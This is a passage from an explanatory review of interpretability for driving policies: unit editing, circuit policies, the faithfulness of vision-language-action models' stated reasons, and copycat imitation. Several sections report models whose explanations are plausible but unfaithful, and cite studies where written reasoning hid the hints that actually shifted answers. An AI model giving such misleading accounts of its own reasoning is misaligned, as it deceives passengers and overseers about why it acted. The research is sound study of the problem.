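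Gagvani and colleagues also edited images, for example by turning green lights red, and compared each unit's response with its effect on braking. The two had the same direction in 61% of cases, with a correlation of only 0.17. All their tests were open-loop, so they don't show what happens when an altered command changes the next image.

### Does a successful edit show understanding?

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have understood the part they edited. The argument runs as follows:

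1. A researcher identifies a part of the network and describes what it does.
2. The researcher edits that part, and the behaviour changes as the description predicts.
3. This would be unlikely if the description were wrong.
4. The description is therefore probably right.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, challenge step 3. They studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads, components that move information between words. Probing picked out 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and a standard edit to those heads made the model's answers more truthful than editing random heads the same way. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each location, random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that one head worked about as well as fine-tuning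 the whole model. Finding an edit that works at one location therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is located there.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the places where a tracing method located facts in a language model did not predict where edits would succeed.

The objection applies less directly to the driving experiment because Wang and Veitch optimised their edits, which gave them many ways to produce the desired behaviour, while Motzkus and Bernhard only set units to zero. A comparison with random sets of three units is missing. If such sets rarely improved the driving score, the choice of units 177, 59 and 71 would look well founded.

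Another problem, raised by Hu and colleagues, is that an edit can show that a part affects behaviour without showing what the part does, because the rest of the system also reacts to the edit. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once by disturbing other circuits that depend on the region, but birds with permanent damage there recover their song. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a missing one.

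A higher driving score is especially weak evidence, because many changes could produce it. Progress fell by 0.100 when the three units were switched off, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new trajectories as more conservative. Any edit that made the model's trajectories more cautious might have raised the collision and drivable-area scores.

More specific predictions would make step 3 more convincing, and Hu and colleagues recommend predicting both what should change and what should stay the same. Suppose an engineer claims that a unit measures how far a parked vehicle intrudes. Switching the unit off should lower the command by 0.002 for the van, by 0.001 if the van intrudes half as far, and not at all on the empty bend. If switching it off changed the command on the empty bend, the label would be wrong or incomplete.

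### Policies with few neurons

A designer can build a policy with so few neurons that people can study each one, instead of taking apart a large network. Mathias Lechner and co-authors did this for lane keeping in 2020 with what they called neural circuit policies. A precursor, *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), based its networks on a small circuit of nerve cells in a worm and described the networks as interpretable "at the cell level". In one task, two neurons with opposing effects kept a pendulum balanced. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018) related each neuron's activity to that of the motor neurons in a small robot as it parked, and found neurons that became active during left turns.

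Later work on lane keeping uses similar evidence. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) compares several small recurrent networks, whose activity depends partly on their earlier activity. It measures interpretability partly by how strongly each neuron's activity correlates with the shape of the road.

This measure could give the wrong neurons high scores. When a car follows its lane, the steering command correlates with the shape of the road, so a neuron that merely copied the command would score highly. A neuron that responded only to parked vans would score badly, although it would be the most useful for explaining the extra 0.002.

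*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) relates the activity of one neuron in a neural circuit policy to the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error, and finds that the neuron provides finer control when the car is to the right of the centre. The researchers also removed neurons and observed how the driving changed, which tests the neurons' effect on the driving more directly than a correlation can.

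A network with few neurons doesn't make the whole policy readable. In the 2026 lane-keeping experiments, a convolutional network processes the camera image first, and the small network receives only its output. An engineer might follow exactly how a signal from the first network raises the curvature by 0.002 without knowing whether the van or its shadow produced that signal. The pure-pursuit formula had the same limitation when a neural network supplied its target point.

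### Intermediate outputs with names

Designers can also train a network to produce quantities that people already understand. Motzkus and Bernhard describe an earlier driving model with separate representations for the drivable area, lane markings and traffic participants. Such outputs show an engineer what the network has detected, but they explain the steering only if the steering depends on them.

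Suppose a steering network has an output w, trained to estimate how many metres a parked vehicle intrudes. For the van, w is 0.5 and the steering command is 0.012. Three different networks could produce these numbers, and an engineer can tell them apart by setting w to zero without changing the image.

| How the network computes the command | Command with w set to zero |
|---|---|
| lane curvature + 0.004w | 0.010 |
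| lane curvature + 0.001w + 0.0015 from unnamed units that respond to the van | 0.0115 |
| 0.012 from unnamed units, with w only displayed | 0.012 |

In the second network, three-quarters of the van's effect bypasses the named output. In the third, all of it does, yet the display would look just as informative. A real example of the third case is the depth map in the planner that Gagvani and colleagues built. The map helps to train the visual features, but the planner doesn't take it as input.

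The network can also use information that doesn't come from the camera. Gagvani and colleagues cite two studies in which the car's past motion alone was enough to do well on open-loop driving benchmarks. Once the car has begun to steer round the van, its past motion predicts the next command well. The network could then detect and display the van correctly but keep turning left because of the car's past motion.

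Even with every bypass removed, w may not measure the quantity it is named after. If w is the only route by which parked vehicles can affect the steering, and training also rewards the network for matching human drivers, the network may learn to set w to 0.5 for a dark patch of tarmac that drivers happened to avoid, because this would improve the steering on those recordings.

An engineer can at least discover this by comparing w with the actual intrusion, because the designer defined what w means before training. If someone labels an autoencoder's unit after training, an engineer can't check the label this way unless that person also states what the unit should measure.

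## Explaining in words, and whether the words are true of the policy

Few passengers could interpret the activity of a unit in a neural network, but anyone can understand "moving left to pass a parked van". A driving model can display a sentence like that beside every steering command, and the sentence can sound right whether or not the van affected the command.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) from how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model" (faithfulness).

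Three invented policies show how these can differ. Each outputs 0.012 on the bend with the van, where following the lane alone would require 0.010, and each displays a reason for the extra 0.002.

| Policy | What raised the command | Command without the van | Displayed reason | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the van | 0.010 | "because of the van" | yes | yes |
| B | a dark patch of tarmac | 0.012 | "because of the van" | yes | no |
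| C | a dark patch of tarmac | 0.012 | "because of the tarmac" | no | yes |

Policy B would have moved left even without the van. A passenger can't tell it from policy A because the van, the movement and the sentence are the same in both cases, but an engineer can remove the van from the image and run both policies again to see which one still moves left.

Jacovi and Goldberg think tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who understood a model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them. Comparing explanations with human-written reference answers has a similar problem, since those answers reflect what people think the model ought to do. Explanations from models that Rudin would call interpretable by design need checking too.

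They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation leaves something out, so they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness. For example, if the van had contributed 0.0015 of the extra 0.002 in the numerical output and the tarmac the rest, "because of the van" would be three-quarters faithful.

### Sentences learned from onlookers

Kim and Canny, who built the steering network with attention weights, worked with three colleagues on *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), which presented an early system for explaining driving in sentences. To create its dataset, BDD-X, people annotated recorded drives with what the car was doing and why. A network learned to generate similar text, and the researchers aligned its attention with that of the controller, the network that predicted the driving.

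The alignment makes the text less likely to mention a van that the controller did not attend to. But attention to the van doesn't show that the van changed the command. The highlighted region may also include the van's shadow, and the annotators would almost always have written "van", so the text could name the van even if the controller was responding to the shadow.

A text generator usually learns by making the human-written sentence as probable as possible, which means minimising

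−log p(y | x)

where y is the sentence and x is the recording. Nothing in this formula depends on how the controller computed its output. If people write "because of the van" whenever a car steers round one, the generator will learn to do the same, whether it is explaining policy A or policy B. Jacovi and Goldberg use this type of system as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. The annotators were also guessing at the reasons of the human drivers they watched.

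Some annotations are poor even as guesses. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises later driving datasets for giving vague advice, such as to be cautious, and for citing superficial causes, such as sunny weather. Some annotators saw the whole video clip before writing, so they could cite events that had not yet happened when the car acted.

A simpler design has the network select reasons from a fixed list. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses four actions (forward, stop, left and right) and 21 reasons, such as "obstacles on the right lane". The network computes the action first and passes it to the part that selects the reasons, so that part at least has the decision it is supposed to explain. The network is scored on whether both action and reason match the dataset's labels. By Jacovi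 and Goldberg's standard, that score measures plausibility, because a network could get a perfect score even if the reasons it reports are not what produced its actions.

### How current models connect text to a path

Many recent driving models generate text before they plan a path. These are vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output both text and a driving action. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives Wayve's LINGO-2 and NVIDIA's Alpamayo as examples.

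Alpamayo is prompted to give its reasoning before the trajectory, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). The reasoning is a single sentence that links a decision to its cause, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". Another part of the model, the action expert, then gradually turns random numbers into a trajectory.

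*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes an action expert that can draw, at each layer, on the language model's stored results for the sentence, the images, the prompt and the car's past motion. The sentence can affect the path, but a van in the images can also affect the path without going through the sentence. In supervised training, the language model learns to reproduce a reference sentence and the action expert learns to reproduce a recorded path. Neither target requires the path to follow from the sentence.

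Other models make the connection differently.

| Model | Text it generates | How the text can affect the path |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 | one sentence with a decision and its cause | the action expert receives it along with the images and past motion |
| AutoVLA | structured reasoning | the path follows the text in one sequence, as coded movements |
| ORION | answers to three rounds of questions | the planner receives a compressed summary instead of the words |
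| OmniDrive | language about the scene | it can't, because the planner doesn't receive it |
| The model of Hosseini Azad and colleagues | reasons from a fixed list | it can't, because the model has already computed the action |

The descriptions of AutoVLA, ORION and OmniDrive come from *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). A connection in the design makes it possible for the text to affect the model's actions, but researchers have to measure how much it does.

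### Do the text and the path agree?

Yu and colleagues collected 150 sentences from Alpamayo 1.5, each with its planned path, in a simulator built from real drives. They first judged the sentences without looking at the paths and found a third unreliable, mostly because the images did not support them. One sentence was an instruction to keep distance from the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

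Of the 100 reliable sentences, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. So only 74 of the original 150 pairs, about half, had both a reliable sentence and a matching path. One person did most of the labelling. The researchers chose scenes to cover many kinds of decision, so these proportions don't describe ordinary driving.

It can be hard to decide whether a path matches "nudge left" when the road bends. In the scene with the trash bin, the car moves from 0.96 m right of the lane centre to 0.54 m left of it, so it does nudge left, by 1.5 m. But because the road bends right, the path ends 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading, which could be mistaken for a contradiction. The opposite mistake is possible on the left-hand bend with the van. Any car that follows the lane there moves left, so "moving left for the van" seems to match the path even if the van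 had no effect.

Yu and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to check for mismatches. When they gave it positions relative to the lane, its false alarms fell from 15 to 4, and it caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, up from 18.

The choice of reference also matters for a result from Manalu and colleagues. They took scenes in which the text stated a move to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. They conclude that the direction stated by the Alpamayo models gives almost no information about where the path goes.

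That conclusion may be too strong, because they describe no correction for bends. Alpamayo's paths cover 6.4 seconds. In that time, a car following the lane at 15 m/s around the bend in the van example ends about 43 m to the left of its initial heading, so a nudge of half a metre to the right would still leave it on the left. If many of Alpamayo's stated moves were nudges within a lane, agreement would be close to chance even if the car carried out every one. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 m apart at the median, which suggests larger manoeuvres such as turns. The 26 mismatches that Yu and colleagues found by hand are better evidence that Alpamayo's text and path sometimes disagree.

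### Changing the text

Researchers can test whether a path depends on the text by replacing the text and leaving everything else alone. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in the CARLA simulator for *VLADriveBench*. As a check, they first reinserted each model's own text through the same procedure, and the output did not change at all.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave Alpamayo 1.5 false sentences on an empty road. A sentence about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 m on average, and one about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 m. A sentence telling it to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. When they kept inserting the sentence about a car while the simulated vehicle drove, the vehicle was 20 m behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. These results show that Alpamayo's text can affect its driving, but they treat the effects as upper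 bounds because NVIDIA trained the model on real recordings, and unfamiliar simulated images may have made it rely more on text than usual.

In ORION, by contrast, the text affected the planned path, but its meaning did not explain the effect. *ORION* (2025) presents the model's planned path as following its reasoning, and text and speed did agree more often in ORION than in the Alpamayo models. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on the empty road. That text shortened the distance planned for the next three seconds by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 m.

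Manalu and colleagues separated meaning from wording in another way. For each scene, they measured how far an edit moved the path and subtracted how far a harmless paraphrase moved it:

effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. The table shows the mean effects in metres. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of blanking the camera images.

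| Model | Text deleted | Stated decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

ORION's figures come from a different dataset from the others. ORION and AutoVLA were affected more by whether any text was present than by the decision it stated. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to changed decisions more than the other models did, but the effect was only 19% as large as that of blanking the cameras.

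Manalu and colleagues call this a weak connection. But blanking the cameras also removes the road, which makes it a very demanding comparison for a sentence about one object. An average shift of 0.64 m is more than the distance the van in our example intrudes into the lane. The measure also ignores direction and combines sideways with forward movement. If an engineer changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and the car moved further left, the edit would still count as having an effect.

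*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing Alpamayo 1.5's text left its path unchanged. This was tested in only one scene, so it doesn't outweigh the other two experiments. The text's influence may vary by scene. Nguyen and colleagues found that its effect on Alpamayo 1.5 depended on how visually prominent an obstacle was.

### A sentence can be true without steering the car

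Suppose an engineer can change the image and the sentence independently in the van example. Here are the commands from three invented policies.

| Image | Sentence | Uses only the sentence | Uses only the image | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van | "nudge left for the van" | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| van | "keep lane" | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| no van | "nudge left for the van" | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
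| no van | "keep lane" | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If the text generator works properly, only the first and last rows occur in normal driving. The policies then steer identically, and the text always agrees with the command.

Editing the text does not change the steering command of the policy that uses only the image. "Nudge left for the van" is still true of that policy, because removing the van lowers the command by 0.002. A sentence can describe a policy correctly without affecting its commands, just as a speedometer can report a car's speed without affecting it. An experiment that changes only the text would therefore be poor evidence that the sentence is false.

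The policy that steers using only the sentence can still give a false explanation, because its text generator might write "van" whenever it detects a shadow. The sentence would then produce the extra 0.002, even though a shadow, not a van, had caused it. To establish that a sentence is faithful, an engineer has to find out what both the text and the steering respond to.

### Changing the scene

Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from camera images. They found scenes in which a model's text gave one object as the reason for its action, erased that object from every relevant image and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. The new text never referred to the missing object as still present, which is good evidence that the text depends on the scene.

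The path did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's sentence changed from nudging right for a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while the path stayed roughly the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened. They also chose an editing program that removes an object's shadow and reflections along with the object. This makes the images more realistic, but the test can't show whether the model responded to a van or to its shadow.

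In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. They counted how often a model's reasoning and path were both appropriate responses to the hazard, with the reasoning giving the hazard as the cause. Alpamayo 1.5 met this standard in 4.6% of cases, and a model they had trained for more consistent reasoning met it in 7.6%. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about three scenes and five, which is too small to show that the training helped. The low scores are more informative, although they may partly reflect the fact that none of the models had been trained on artificially edited images.

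Another approach is to ask a model directly about causes. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions about recorded scenes. They call an object active if removing it would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading, and a distractor if it could not plausibly have affected the car. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, while guessing would score 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, but the general-purpose model that shares its language backbone also scored 70.6%. Some low scores may reflect trouble with the answer format, since unreadable answers counted as wrong.

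Across the models, accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to accuracy in predicting paths (r = −0.1). Fluent text is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the scene. But the questions concern why the recorded car behaved as it did, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still give a false account of its own steering.

### Consistency and faithfulness

Text and path are consistent if the path does what the text states. Foutter and colleagues argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. In their strict definition, a faithful model first describes the scene (z₁), uses the description to justify a move (z₂), uses the justification to name a decision (z₃), and uses only the decision to produce the path (a). If o stands for the images and other observations, the probabilities have to satisfy

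p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

In such a model, each step depends on the one before, so a contradiction between steps shows that a model doesn't meet the definition. Consistent steps don't show that it does, because a model can generate consistent text and compute the path without using that text.

The text and the path can also agree because they share a cause. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as well as images. An instruction to turn left could lead it to produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left, even if the sentence had no effect on the path.

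The strict definition is hard to apply to steering because its last term depends on the decision alone, so "nudge left" must lead to the same range of paths on every road. But following the lane takes a curvature of 0.010 per metre on a bend with a radius of 100 m and 0.005 per metre on one with a radius of 200 m. Unless the decision included numbers, a model that met the definition could not stay in its lane on both. It would be more reasonable to require that the sentence correctly report why the car departed from the lane's curvature, and to let the image supply the rest of the information needed to steer.

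Checking whether the text and the path are consistent can be useful even when nobody knows whether the text is faithful. Yu and colleagues examined 100 reliable sentences and found that 7 of the 26 paths inconsistent with their text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones. A mismatch could therefore serve as a warning, although most mismatches were harmless and two unsafe paths agreed with their text.

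### Can training make the text faithful?

Developers can reward a model for text that agrees with its path. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to obtain more reward, improved consistency by 37%. Manalu and colleagues say the released version of Alpamayo-R1 didn't have this training, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 did. Nguyen and colleagues found that text affected the path more strongly in Alpamayo 1.5 than in Alpamayo-R1. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, but they also say the newer model has a stronger language backbone and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

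Foutter and colleagues compared methods for training their own planner. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, they used the language model Gemini to judge whether the scene, each step of the reasoning and the path were all consistent.

| Training | Fully consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Copying examples only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Then rewarded for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
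| Then rewarded for accurate paths and consistency | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The consistency reward came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's judgements, so using Gemini to score the results probably favours that method. The reward also encourages the driving model to write text that fits its path, and text can fit the path without describing how the model chose it.

Similar problems occur in general language models. *RFEval* (2026), which altered models' written reasoning to see how they responded, found that faithfulness varied considerably between models and tasks, and that reinforcement-learning-style training could reduce it. Accurate answers were neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning. In an earlier experiment by Turpin and co-authors, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, hints shifted models' answers by up to 36%, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

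### How far left is "slightly left"?

Even a faithful sentence can give little information about the size of a movement. The trash-bin manoeuvre was a nudge of 1.5 m. In another scene, annotators accepted a sideways movement of about 3 m as a nudge because the car stayed in its lane, but one of the language models checking for mismatches rejected it as too large. The van in our example changes the car's position by 22 cm in the first second, which "nudge left" would also describe.

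Suppose retraining halves the policy's response to the van, from 0.002 to 0.001. The car now moves only 11 cm further left in that second, but the display can still read "nudge left for the van". That sentence would be consistent with the path and faithful about the cause, but a reader could not tell from it that the car was passing closer to the van.

Vague words also make it easier for text and driving to agree. Nguyen and colleagues assign a phrase such as "maintain speed" to every action it could plausibly mean, and count text and driving as aligned if their possible meanings overlap. At speeds between 2 and 4 m/s, the Alpamayo models kept a roughly steady speed in nearly every case, whether the text called for speeding up or slowing down, and some of these cases still counted as aligned. This leniency is understandable because people use the phrases loosely, but it means the rate of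 agreement can be high even when the text has no bearing on the speed.

### Wrong explanations and trust

Atakishiyev and colleagues report that researchers have studied explanations for end-to-end driving mainly as a way to increase public trust. More trust is good only if the policy deserves it, and a false explanation can mislead a passenger about whether it does.

Passengers can catch some false sentences by looking out of the window. If the display mentions a vehicle ahead and the lane is empty, they have good reason to trust the car less. They get no such warning with policy B, because its sentence fits both the van and the car's movement. They may expect it to leave room for the next van, when it actually responds to tarmac. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when someone takes it to be the model's real reasoning and acts on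 it. They also cite work by Kaur and co-authors showing that even experts are prone to trust explanations too much.

An unfaithful explanation can still help people decide when to rely on a system. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine one that highlights sensible words when the model is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Similarly, a car might display fluent sentences when it was driving well and garbled ones when it was about to make a mistake. Passengers who took over at the first garbled sentence would be safer but would learn nothing about why the car steered as it did. An experiment that measures only whether explanations improve people's decisions therefore can't show whether the explanations are faithful.

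### Human drivers make up reasons too

People also explain their driving afterwards, and as Lipton pointed out, the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the action. A driver who says "I moved left for the van" may have reacted before thinking about it. If we accept such explanations from people, it may seem unfair to demand more of a policy.

A human driver who says "I moved over to give the van room" may have invented the reason. But a passenger can assume, as a driving examiner does, that the driver sees and reacts much as other people do, and so will probably leave room for the next van. The passenger can't assume this of a policy that gives the same explanation, because it may have learned the sentence from people while learning to steer from patches of tarmac.

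A policy is also much easier to check than a human driver. An engineer can edit the van out of the image, run the policy again, and compare the new command and sentence with the originals, whereas nobody can put a driver back on the same bend in the same state of mind without the van. People's limited knowledge of their own reasons is therefore a poor excuse for not testing a policy's sentences.

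The comparison with people is a reason not to demand perfect faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect of any explanation. A manufacturer that has not tested whether its sentences are true of the policy could still display them as "justifications", in the ISO/IEC draft's sense, as long as they are true of the road scene.

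## Time, feedback and purpose in explaining a manoeuvre

An engineer can check an explanation such as "nudge left for the van" by erasing the van from an image and running the policy again. That test covers only one command, but a nudge takes several seconds and about a hundred commands, and each command depends partly on where the earlier ones put the car.

### From one frame to three seconds

The toy policy used so far outputs the lane curvature plus 0.004 for each metre by which the van intrudes. It takes no account of the car's position in the lane, so it would keep moving left for as long as the van was in view. A more realistic version eases off as the car moves over:

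command = lane curvature + 0.004 × (w − y) − 0.12 × h

Here w is the van's intrusion in metres, y is the car's distance to the left of the lane centre in metres, and h is the car's heading in radians, measured to the left of the lane's direction. A single image is enough to work out y and h, because the lane markings show both. At the start both are zero, so the command is 0.012 as before. The table shows the car's progress at 15 m/s, with the van in view throughout.

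| Time | Distance left of lane centre | Heading relative to the lane | Command | Command with the van erased from this image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0° | 0.0120 | 0.0100 |
| 1 s | 13 cm | 0.7° left | 0.0101 | 0.0081 |
| 2 s | 29 cm | 0.5° left | 0.0097 | 0.0077 |
| 3 s | 40 cm | 0.3° left | 0.0098 | 0.0078 |

The earlier figure of 22 cm after one second is based on the command staying 0.002 higher for the whole second, but here the command falls as the car moves.

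After one second, the command is almost the same as on an empty bend with the car in the lane centre. If the empty bend is the reference, there is almost no difference to explain, even though the car is in the middle of steering round a van. A second later, the policy outputs 0.0097 rather than the 0.010 the bend requires, because the car is already left of the centre and pointing left. It got there because of the van in the earlier images.

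Erasing the van from any one image lowers that command by 0.002. If this were a steady push to the left, it would move the car two metres in three seconds, five times as far as the car actually moves. Averaging doesn't help either, because the average of all 90 commands is 0.0101.

It is better to ask about the whole manoeuvre, such as why the car is 40 cm left of the lane centre after three seconds. If an engineer erases the van from every image and lets the car move accordingly, the car stays in the centre, so the van accounts for all 40 cm. This test needs a simulator that can render what the camera would have seen from the car's new positions, and simulator errors can build up over the three seconds.

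The explanation also depends on when the span starts. Suppose the engineer erases the van only from one second onwards, when the car is already 13 cm left of the centre. The car then ends up 11 cm left of the centre, so the engineer attributes 29 cm of the final offset to the van and the rest to the car's earlier position. For a passenger, the span should start before the policy first responds to the van. An engineer investigating a sudden twitch may need only the frame in which it happened.

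### Copying the last command

In this toy policy, earlier commands affect later ones only by changing the car's position and heading. Many policies also receive past images, the car's speed or their own previous commands, which gives them a shortcut.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes policies trained to imitate an expert that fail because they mistake something that accompanies the expert's actions for a cause of them. In its example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This works well on the recordings but not on the road, where the light stays off until the network itself brakes. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and drives well.

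To test the idea, De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for simple control tasks and Atari games. These policies matched held-out recordings almost perfectly, but when they had to act, they either needed many more demonstrations than policies without the extra input or failed completely. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving experiment in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision figures vary widely, so they are weaker evidence than the averages suggest.

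Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the most common form of this the copycat problem. They expect it when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover the previous action from its inputs. Steering easily meets the first condition. Suppose a human driver steers the three-second course in the table. A policy that repeats the driver's last command is wrong by 0.002 in the one image where the van first appears, and by about 0.0001 or less in the other 89. A policy that ignores the van but is otherwise correct is wrong by 0.002 in all 90. The copying policy's squared error is nearly 90 times smaller. But on the road, with no driver to copy, it would never start to steer round the van.

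Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the clone. The more predictable a clone was compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

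The problem persists in recent systems. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a policy to fly a simulated drone through forests. Its error on recorded flights was only 0.02 to 0.04 m/s, yet it failed on all 60 missions. Lee then swapped each of the policy's inputs in turn for the same input from another moment. Swapping the previous command changed the output by a median of 0.85 m/s, while swapping the image or the goal changed it by 0.01 m/s. When Lee withheld the previous command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead. Further training, in which an expert labelled situations the policy had reached, raised the success rate to 21%, but the policy still copied its previous command on the expert's recordings. Lee trained each version only once and in simulation, so the success rates could easily change. The swap results are much clearer, and the same test would be easy to run on a steering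 policy.

Predicting further ahead may help. *BPP* (2026), which covers robots that learn from their own history, reports that training a policy to predict 50 actions at a time instead of 10 made it rely less on misleading correlations with the past. This makes sense for steering, since repeating 0.012 is an excellent guess for the next thirtieth of a second but after three seconds puts the car two metres left of the lane centre instead of 40 cm. However, a planner that predicts a whole path can still score well by extrapolating, because the paths in driving datasets depend heavily on how the car was already moving, as Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) point out in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. Their benchmark pairs the same second of past driving with several different destinations, so no single extrapolation can reach them all.

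### "Because I was already turning"

If a copycat policy is still steering left after the van has gone, the faithful explanation is that its last command was to steer left. "Moving left for the van" would sound better but hide the defect.

An explanation that cites the car's own movement doesn't always reveal a fault. In the table, the car's leftward heading after two seconds is a real reason for the command of 0.0097, and the toy policy is working properly. Pointing left makes its next command less leftward, which corrects the movement, whereas having steered left makes a copycat's next command more leftward, which prolongs the movement.

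It is reasonable for a policy to continue its earlier steering to some extent, because good drivers steer smoothly. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) therefore compares how much a policy's actions depend on its past actions with how much the expert's do, and counts only the excess as copying.

Dependence on past commands can also mislead an engineer who tests one image at a time. Suppose a policy computes

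command = 0.95 × last command + 0.05 × (lane curvature + 0.004 × w)

and has settled at 0.012. Erasing the van from the current image lowers the command only to 0.0119, so the van looks almost irrelevant. Erasing it from every image brings the command down to 0.010. This policy does respond to vans, but slowly. It takes almost half a second, or about seven metres of road, to make half of its adjustment.

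### What should it have done?

The counterfactuals discussed earlier change the scene and ask what the policy would have output. One can also keep the starting situation and change the actions. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for the sequence of actions closest to the original that would have had a better outcome. Their main example is insulin dosing, where the question is which slightly different doses would have controlled a patient's blood sugar better. "Better" means a higher total reward, a score that the designers define. The distance between the original actions a and the alternatives a′ is

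D = Σ |aᵢ − aᵢ′| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

where δ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.

If the car passed too close to the van, this method might recommend 0.013 instead of 0.012 for the first second. That could be useful advice about what the car should have done, but it doesn't explain why the car did what it did. The calculation depends on the recorded actions, the reward and how the world responds, so a policy that responds to vans and one that responds to shadows would receive the same advice if they had steered identically.

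Dong and colleagues tested their method on diabetes control and on landing a simulated spacecraft, but not on steering, for which the distance would need changing first. With δ = 0.0001, a value chosen here for illustration, changing one command from 0.010 to 0.012 adds 0.002/0.0101, or about 0.2, to the distance. On a nearly straight road, changing it from 0.0001 to 0.0021 adds 0.002/0.0002 = 10, about 50 times as much, although both changes move the car sideways by the same amount. A search that minimised this distance would therefore favour changing the steering on bends over changing it on straights, regardless of which manoeuvre was better.

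Dividing a change by the original action makes sense for insulin, where doubling a small dose is a big change. In steering, zero curvature is the middle of the scale, so it would be better to divide every change by the same amount, or to measure the distance in metres between the two paths.

"Closest" may also be undefined. If a slightly larger command would have been slightly better, then any small enough increase gives a higher reward, and so does half that increase, so there is no smallest improving change. Dong and colleagues instead maximise the reward minus λ times the distance, so the size of the recommended change depends on the weight λ.

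### Comparing predicted values

Reinforcement learning allows another kind of explanation. Many of its methods learn to predict the value of an action, meaning the total future reward if the policy takes that action now and then continues as usual. An engineer can explain why the policy chose one action rather than another by comparing their values. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) covers methods that contrast the outcomes of different actions and methods that contrast the objectives behind them.

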